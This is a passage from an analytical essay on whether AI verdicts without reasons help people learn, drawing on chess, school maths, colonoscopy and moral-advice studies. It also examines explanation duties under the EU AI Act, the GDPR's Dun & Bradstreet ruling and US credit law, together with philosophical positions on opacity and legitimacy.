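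In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, while AlphaZero moved it two squares further. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster could explain in their own words that AlphaZero's move provokes a pawn advance, which gives White something to attack later. The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four new ones afterward. But the teaching sometimes failed. Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle on the same concept afterward.

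These results may not contradict the claim that bare verdicts teach little about new cases, because the grandmasters had more than verdicts. The lines of calculation showed them what would happen if the opponent replied differently, and they had years of chess knowledge from which to work out why a move was good. A first-year student probably could not learn from the dialysis tool in this way, but a kidney specialist might, especially if she could see how its recommendation changed when she altered a patient's record.

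The study has no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice or easier puzzles may explain some of the improvement. A player could also have raised his score by learning what kind of move AlphaZero tends to choose. However, Schut and colleagues report that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new puzzles but chose another, which counted as a failure. The scores may therefore understate how much they learned.

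### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

The clearest reason not to judge an AI system by how well people do while using it comes from a school experiment. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then lost access to it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, this was a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school, held over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutoring version that gave hints but not the answer, and some without AI.

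According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test of the same topic. Pupils with a tutoring version of the chatbot solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, but did no better on the test.

The pupils might not have warned her either. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that those who used AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. A Stanford page on the study under its earlier title, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the researchers' explanation that pupils used GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice. The tutoring version largely prevented the harm, which fits the finding about meals that people learn more when they have to reach the answer themselves. Still, this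 is a modest result given that the tutoring version more than doubled the number of problems pupils solved.

AI-written help can have better results than this. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants in which people who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17% and people who received no help improved by 1.85%. The hints came as part of a set of exercises, whereas the pupils in Turkey could ask the ordinary chatbot for whatever they liked. The results may therefore differ more because of how learners used the help than because of who or what wrote it.

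The Turkish trial is stronger evidence than the chess study because it was large and randomised. Its main limits are that it covered one school and one subject and used GPT-4, which is now an old model. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, which should help pupils who study its solutions but might also make copying more tempting.

### Doctors examining patients without the detector

Some doctors already use AI that gives verdicts without reasons. During a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, detection software points out possible polyps in real time. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* describes a Danish trial with 795 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 59.1% of patients examined with the software and 46.6% of those examined without it.

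In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI software after it had come into routine use. According to a 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers compared unassisted examinations by 19 experienced doctors in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including patients' age and sex.

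Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance on AI was partly responsible. That is possible, but the study was not a randomised trial. Once doctors had the software, they may have examined different kinds of patients without it, or something else may have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

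A newer trial did not show the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

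| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between the patients in each phase, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change in the less experienced doctors' polyp detection between the first and last phases. The unadjusted results suggest that these doctors kept more than half of their improvement, but in the last phase they saw older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes make polyps more likely. The software helped these doctors find polyps but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, did not measurably teach them to find more on their own.

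This study does not exactly replicate the Polish one, which counted adenomas rather than polyps above a certain size. Its results are also compatible with some loss of skill. Among the experienced doctors, a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, is within the statistical uncertainty. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's result reassuring. On this evidence, loss of skill in colonoscopy is a real possibility but not an established effect.

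Finding polyps also depends largely on attention and a trained eye. A doctor who overlooks one after months of using the software may still know what polyps are and why they should be removed. The colonoscopy studies are therefore better evidence about tacit skill, like that of the nurse in the waiting room, than about whether doctors understand their decisions.

### Moral advice with and without an argument

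In the experiments on meals, exercise, chess, mathematics and polyps, researchers could check answers against a standard, even if it was only one specialist's opinion. These experiments test skill and factual knowledge, so they bear on moral judgement only by analogy. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested moral advice directly. In May 2023, they asked people online whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five others.

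Before answering, participants read advice that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some saw only the recommendation, and others also saw ChatGPT's argument for it. Krügel and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. They analysed the answers of the 1,269 people who afterwards correctly identified who had advised them and what the advice was. The table shows how many thought it right to push the stranger.

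| Advice | Advised in favour | Advised against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of ChatGPT's advice made a difference of 43 percentage points when the advice came with an argument and 54 when it didn't. The effect of the argument was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that it made the advice more influential. Yet participants rated the advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.29). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people accept any advice that gets them out of a dilemma and find reasons for it afterwards. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it separately.

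The arguments may also have added little, because anyone who reads about the bridge can see that five lives are more than one and that pushing a man to his death is terrible. Reasons are more likely to matter when they draw attention to something a person has overlooked, as when Dave's doctor reads about the meals Dave would no longer enjoy. An experiment with a familiar dilemma cannot show whether such reasons would change people's judgements.

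Of the four outcomes, this experiment comes closest to measuring reliance, but it has no group without advice to show how many people would have given the same answer anyway. It does not measure accuracy, because philosophers disagree about the right answer. The plausibility ratings measure what people thought of the advice, not whether they felt they understood the issue. Most importantly for the question of understanding, participants never judged a new case without help. People who read an argument might have handled a new dilemma better than people who read only a recommendation, even though the two groups gave similar answers about the bridge.

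Researchers could study later moral judgement without using a dilemma that divides philosophers. They could tell two groups that a doctor should not speak to Mr Hale's daughter about his illness before asking him, and give only one group the reason, that he should decide who knows. A week later, both groups would judge two new cases without any advice. In one, the patient has said nothing about what his wife may know, and in the other, he has asked the hospital to keep her informed. Participants who had learned only a rule against telling relatives would say the doctor should keep quiet in both cases, while those who had grasped the reason would say the doctor should speak to the second patient's wife. To score the answers, the researchers would only have to agree that the two cases differ, which is much easier than agreeing about the bridge dilemma.

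## What explanation rules should require when the stakes are high

People in these experiments often followed an AI system's advice but did little better once they no longer had it. Explanation laws mostly address a different problem, which is that banks, employers and public bodies use software to make decisions and don't say why. A rule could aim for a reliable verdict, an account of how the system reached it, or an understanding of why it is right. The main European and American rules mostly require an account of the system. Whether that is enough depends on who receives the explanation and what they need to use it for.

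### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and Annex III lists these uses. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that other EU safety laws cover, such as a medical device, and Annex I lists those laws. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider, and the bank or hospital that uses it the deployer.

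Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. Providers do much of this through instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and known risks. Suppose the dialysis tool's instructions said it had been right about 95 patients in 100, but few of those patients had weak hearts. The doctor would learn to be careful about relying on it for Mr Hale, but not why dialysis is right for anyone. The instructions must also describe any features that help to explain the system's output, but only "where applicable", so a provider could argue that an opaque system has none.

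Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand a system's limits, resist relying on it automatically, and disregard or reverse its output. This lets the doctor reject a recommendation, but if the screen shows only "offer dialysis", she has little to help her decide when to do so.

Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (current text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The "main elements of the decision" could include the reasons that justify it, which would make this the most demanding of the three articles. But a bank could also read the phrase as requiring only a list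 of the factors it took into account. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A list of factors would often not be enough for that.

Most of this is not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation lists late technical standards among the reasons compliance has been harder than expected. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the duties for Annex III systems, including Articles 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For products under Annex I they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level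 applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that those products still include medical devices.

Article 86's status is less clear. The amended Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, does not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so formally the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk for its use do not apply until December 2027. If a bank refuses someone a loan today, that person may therefore not yet be able to use the right.

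Mr Hale may not have the right, because Article 86 covers only the uses in Annex III. If the dialysis tool is high-risk solely because it is a medical device, he cannot use the article to ask about its role in his treatment and would depend on the ordinary medical duty to inform patients before they consent.

### A phone contract in Vienna

The EU's data-protection law (GDPR) already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* sets out what that means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score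 it sent her showed very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor, and a list of other scores to check hers against. The EU court instead held that CK has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this. The agency must also explain why the score it sent her differed from the assessment that led to the refusal. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see.

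The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose Mrs Lund applies to the bank whose model puts the risk of default at *d*²/10 per cent for debts of *d* thousand pounds. The bank refuses anyone at 10% or above. She owes £12,000, so the model puts her risk at 14.4%. The bank could tell her that it would have approved the loan if her debts had been below £10,000. This explanation is true of the model and short enough to be useful, but she still wouldn't know why the bank draws the line at 10%, or whether 14.4% of people with her debts actually default.

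The judgment therefore requires a faithful explanation but not a justification. This suits its purpose of letting people give their view of a decision and contest it, because CK can't object to the use of her age or address until she knows that the agency used it. But it may not be possible to explain a very complicated model both accurately and concisely. The court said only that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, which gives lenders a reason to choose a model they can describe.

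The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, though an earlier ruling in the SCHUFA case widened this category. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. It is an open question whether a doctor who nearly always follows a tool draws strongly on it in this sense. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation only where no other EU law provides the same right, so it adds nothing where the GDPR already gives one. The GDPR may change, since the Commission has proposed amendments, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the Parliament and Council are still negotiating them.

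### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender may not say only that her score was too low.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, such a notice must give the lender's actual reasons but need not make them understandable to the applicant. Lenders must name the factors they used, even if an applicant could not see what a factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with repaying a loan. They need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. For example, a notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

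In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation, issued guidance that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex to explain. Further guidance in 2023 warned lenders against just ticking the closest reason on a standard form. The Bureau can easily undo guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. But it cannot abolish the duty to give specific reasons, because Congress wrote that duty into the Act. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to change Regulation B's rules on discrimination would not change this duty.

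| Rule | Does it secure a reliable verdict? | An account of the system? | An understanding of why the decision is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Partly: the provider must state accuracy and limits | Yes, for the deployer | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Partly: a person can overrule the system | Enough to oversee it | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, of the system's role | Perhaps, through the "main elements" |
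| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | No, though it may expose errors | Yes, for the person affected | No |
| US credit rules | No | The main factors only | No |

(The AI Act deals with accuracy in a separate article, which requires an "appropriate" level of it.)

### Tested reliability as enough

One response to the table is that the right-hand column doesn't matter. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. On this view, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output if the system has passed the tests that medicine sets for drugs and devices. Doctors prescribe some drugs because randomised trials show that they work, even though decades of research have not established how. It would be odd to refuse a patient an equally well-tested prediction because nobody can explain it.

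Supporters of this view also think explanations can do harm. A heat map of a lung scan shows which areas most influenced the system's output, but not which features of those areas did. The doctor will probably assume it was whatever she finds suspicious. She then feels that the system has confirmed her opinion, when it may have picked up something else.

Holm's main objection comes from shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. The doctor can tell the patient that the system is accurate and what the side effects are, but not why this operation is likely to go better than a less drastic one, which most patients would want to know before agreeing to it.

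This is a good objection, but it does not quite support Holm's view that doctors need an explanation of why the system produced its output. The patient is asking about her cancer, so she needs a justification, which a surgeon might give her in two sentences.

Defenders of validation can also reply that trials often help patients choose without explaining how the treatments work. If 90 in 100 women like her are alive ten years after the larger operation and 89 after the smaller one, she may decide that a gain of one in a hundred does not justify the larger operation. But a ranking does not contain those figures, and as Holm points out, the choice also depends on what she values. So validation can be enough to justify relying on a prediction, but the hospital should then present it as a prediction, alongside the alternatives.

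The comparison with drugs also makes many AI systems look better than they are. Drug trials usually test whether patients do better, whereas AI developers often test only whether predictions match past records. A tablet also stays the same from one hospital to the next, but a model may do worse in a new hospital, as the kidney-injury models did when the times of the blood tests changed.

### Durán's broader idea of reliability

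*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) offers a theory of reliability, computational reliabilism, that avoids some of these problems. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it usually gives true outputs. Nobody has to trace how it reached a particular output. "Reliability indicators" make an algorithm reliable, or at least give people grounds to call it reliable. Some concern its technical performance, others the scientific practice in which people build and use it, and others how a community of experts examines and accepts its results. People trust microscopes on similar grounds, such as the laws of optics, the observer's skill and criticism from other scientists.

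Durán uses a notorious 2016 study to show why accuracy alone is not enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. When they shuffled the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the network had found a real pattern in the photographs. But the curve of a man's mouth does not justify believing that he is a criminal. On Durán's account, the network fails because the scientific practice behind it is bad, whatever its score.

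Durán adds that transparency would not have helped, since one cannot justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it. That is true, but an account of a system is often more useful for finding out that an output is baseless than for showing that it is right. Anyone who learned that the network relied on the curve of the mouth would have an excellent reason to disbelieve its output. Durán concedes in a note that a defender of explanations might say something like this.

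A more serious problem for computational reliabilism is how to decide which group of patients to use when judging a tool's reliability. The dialysis tool may be reliable for kidney patients in general but poor for those who, like Mr Hale, have weak hearts. Durán can answer that good scientific practice includes testing a system on the groups in which it might fail, and that experts know where to look. But then somebody has to understand what makes one patient relevantly different from another. Under his theory, the people who vouch for the tool need that understanding instead of the doctor, which is reasonable only if they have tested the tool on patients like hers.

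### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed that people stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain them. Her paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. Rudin wanted developers to build readable models from the start, and suggested that nobody should deploy an opaque model where a readable one performs equally well.

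One of her examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system whose formula is secret.

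Holm reports a reply to the claim that explanations must be wrong. The ideal gas law treats gases as simpler than they are, yet it still explains a great deal about how they behave. The reply is fair but limited, because physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, such as at high pressures, while the user of an approximate explanation seldom knows when it fails.

A more damaging objection is that a readable model may still give no good reason for its verdict. A 19-year-old man with a clean record can see exactly why the model in Rudin's example predicts his arrest, and that the prediction has nothing to do with anything he has done. Readability does help him contest the rule, because his lawyer can ask in court whether age and sex should count, which is much harder when the formula is secret. But it doesn't teach a judge how to decide the next case well.

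Rudin thought that the trade-off between accuracy and readability was largely a myth for data with meaningful features, such as credit histories. The trade-off is harder to deny for scans and free text. Where a readable system is less accurate, it can make up for some of the loss by helping users catch its mistakes. Suppose an opaque system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and a readable one makes 60. If the user of the readable system catches 15 of its mistakes and wrongly overrules it 3 times, 48 mistakes remain, slightly fewer than with the opaque system. If she catches only 5, she does worse than with the opaque one. Developers can measure how often users catch mistakes and wrongly overrule a system before they choose one. They should not assume that she will catch 15, because people in the exercise experiment often followed bad advice that came with an explanation.

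### A duty to consider the person

The arguments so far treat explanations as a way to make better decisions. David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl object to opaque systems for a different reason. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, they argue that people who make high-stakes decisions about others, such as whether to grant a loan or parole, owe them a duty of consideration, and that relying on an opaque system can violate it. The duty governs both what the decision-maker knows and how she acts on it.

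A loan officer who reads "decline" on her screen and passes it on to Mrs Lund may have good evidence that the system is reliable. But the officer doesn't know which facts about Mrs Lund count against the loan, so those facts affect her decision only through the system's output. Mrs Lund could reasonably complain that nobody at the bank had thought about her application, even if the refusal was correct.

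But the applicant might care more about getting the loan. Suppose that out of 100 applicants who would repay, a careful officer approves 80 and an opaque system approves 90. Relying on the officer would deny loans to ten more people who deserved them. Grant, Behrends and Basl can accept this example, because they claim only that violating the duty counts heavily against using opaque systems, and other reasons could outweigh it. Their argument is strongest where the gain in accuracy is small or where consideration is easy to give. It also allows the officer to let the system sort the applications, as long as she looks at the relevant facts herself before refusing anyone.

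Khalili (2023) argues in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies* that opaque systems suit users who don't care why a decision is right, and that people who don't care about this fail to develop their capacity for moral judgement. For decisions such as appointing university staff, he thinks applicants should always be able to learn the criteria and assess whether they are fair, but he has no objection to people driving a car without understanding engines.

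A doctor may care about reasons and still follow an opaque recommendation because it gives her patient the best chance. Khalili could reply that the problem is the habit the doctor forms by doing this for years. That worry is plausible, but it is a psychological claim, and a rule based on it would need better evidence. The colonoscopy studies do not support it because finding polyps is a different skill.

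### Power and the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that explanations are owed first to the political community, and only then to the individual. He starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape the lives of people who cannot do the same in return. The company behind COMPAS could change bail decisions across dozens of American jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. In Lazar's terms, the company helps to *govern*, meaning to settle and enforce the norms by which an institution works.

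The argument then goes:

1. Governing power is legitimate only if those who hold it follow proper procedures and have the right to hold it.
2. Both conditions require publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether the conditions are met.
3. They can find this out only if those in power can explain how they decide.
4. So those who govern by means of computational systems must be able to explain them.

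Lazar illustrates the step to publicity with a town that lets a computer secretly choose 100 litter constables at random and keep no record. The next day, a stranger who says she is a constable orders someone to pick up a wrapper. Nobody can check her claim, so it is hard to see how her order gives anyone a reason to obey, even if the computer did choose her.

On this view, officials can owe an explanation even for a correct decision. If a bail court uses a system that no authorised body has ever approved, a defendant who received the right decision may have no complaint, but everyone else does. Lazar also concludes that officials need not explain every decision as they make it. They have to be able to explain when asked, and an account of the whole system will often serve better than thousands of individual letters.

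Most citizens will never read such an account, and would not follow it if they did. They already accept that aircraft are safe because inspectors certify them, and an independent auditor's report on an AI system could likewise help to satisfy publicity. Lazar's standard requires only what a reasonably competent citizen needs to tell whether power is being used properly, which is much less than how the model works. But certification alone would not be enough, because the auditor also exercises power. If she says only "approved", citizens are again taking a verdict without its reasons. She would have to publish what she tested and what counted as a pass.

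His argument applies less well to one bank among many than to a bail court or a benefits office, because Mrs Lund can apply to another bank. It applies fairly well to a credit agency whose scores every bank uses. In all of these cases, the argument does not require anyone to understand why a particular decision is right.

### One refusal and one treatment

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern explanations for different recipients. The table compares what each party needs when the bank refuses Mrs Lund and when the hospital's tool shows "offer dialysis" for Mr Hale.

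| | Mrs Lund's loan | Mr Hale's dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The facts that count against the loan, and how much is prediction and how much bank policy | How his fluid, his heart and his wishes bear on treatment, and how the tool does with weak hearts |
| Person affected | Which data counted, whether they are correct, what would have changed the result and how to contest it | What life would be like with and without dialysis, and how much time each might give him |
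| Auditor | Results for comparable applicants, and a way to rerun applications with one detail changed | Accuracy for different groups of patients, and whether patients treated on its advice do better |
| Developer | Which inputs cause mistakes, and whether they will mean the same next year | Whether the tool relies on proxies such as hospital stays |

Mrs Lund reads that the bank would have approved her with debts below £10,000. She asks to see her data and finds that the £12,000 on file includes a £3,000 loan she has already repaid. Her real debts are £9,000, which gives a risk of 8.1%, and the bank approves her application. A faithful explanation and a right to correct her file were enough, even though she hasn't learned why debts matter to lenders or whether the cut-off is fair. A justification that mentioned only "the applicant's level of debt" would have sounded sensible but might have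 left the mistake in place.

The same kind of explanation would be nearly useless to Mr Hale. If the doctor told him that the tool would have advised against dialysis with two fewer hospital stays, he would learn something about the software but little about his treatment. He needs to hear that dialysis would remove the fluid that makes him breathless, that his weak heart makes the sessions riskier, and that he can refuse or stop. If the tool is only a medical device, Article 86 gives him no right to an explanation of its role, but that is a small loss because a good talk with the doctor matters more.

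The doctor needs more than her patient does, since she has to tell him all this truthfully. If she cannot, she is passing on a recommendation that neither of them understands. She would also benefit from knowing how the tool works, especially when she disagrees with its recommendation. Lim and colleagues quote Kempt and Nagel's remark that without reasons a disagreement "is not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". This is a reason to give doctors such information where it exists, but not to ban every system that lacks it.

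Auditors and developers need access that would only confuse other people. A rule can give different people different information, as the Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets shows by letting an authority see what the customer may not. Rules that require a single "explanation" encourage a company to write one paragraph and send it to everyone.

### When the user has to judge the next case

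The claim that a bare verdict does not settle similar cases supports a duty to give reasons, but only to users who will have to decide cases without the system or who are supposed to notice when it is wrong. The doctor is in both positions. She sees patients at a clinic without the tool, and Article 14 will make someone like her responsible for overruling it. A hospital that gives her only "offer dialysis" has not equipped her to make these judgements.

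In that case she is owed a justification and enough information about the tool to know where it fails. The law could also require more than text on a screen, since the experiments show that people can read explanations and learn little from them. A regulator could require a provider to test its explanations on users before claiming that they support human oversight. Only half the users would see the explanations. Both groups would then face some cases in which the system is wrong, and some new cases without the system. If the explanations made no difference, the provider could not count them as a safeguard. Such a test would be cheap compared with a drug trial, and it would measure whether the explanations serve the rule's purpose.

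The argument has much less force for an automatic defibrillator, the device kept in places such as railway stations that analyses a collapsed person's heartbeat and determines whether to give a shock. It makes only one kind of decision, manufacturers can test it on large numbers of recorded heartbeats, and its verdict is useful only when the machine is there to give the shock. A passer-by who stopped to read its reasons would delay treatment. The developer and the regulator should know how it can fail, but the user needs only clear instructions.

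Few systems fully meet all of those conditions. A narrow, well-tested tool may still be out of service one day in a hundred, so a doctor who makes 300 such decisions a year would make about three without it. For those three, a colleague on call may help more than years of explanations. Doctors don't always need explanations to deal with errors either. When a laboratory reports an implausible potassium level, the doctor orders a second test and learns more from it than from an account of the analyser.

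If a tool is narrow and reliable, its user no longer needs to judge its outputs, so the duty to explain them to the user falls away, but the duty to explain them to the people affected remains. If the bank's model were nearly perfect and never went down, the loan officer could follow it without learning anything about credit. Mrs Lund would still need to know what had counted against her, because the model can't take into account that she repaid the £3,000 if her file doesn't show it.
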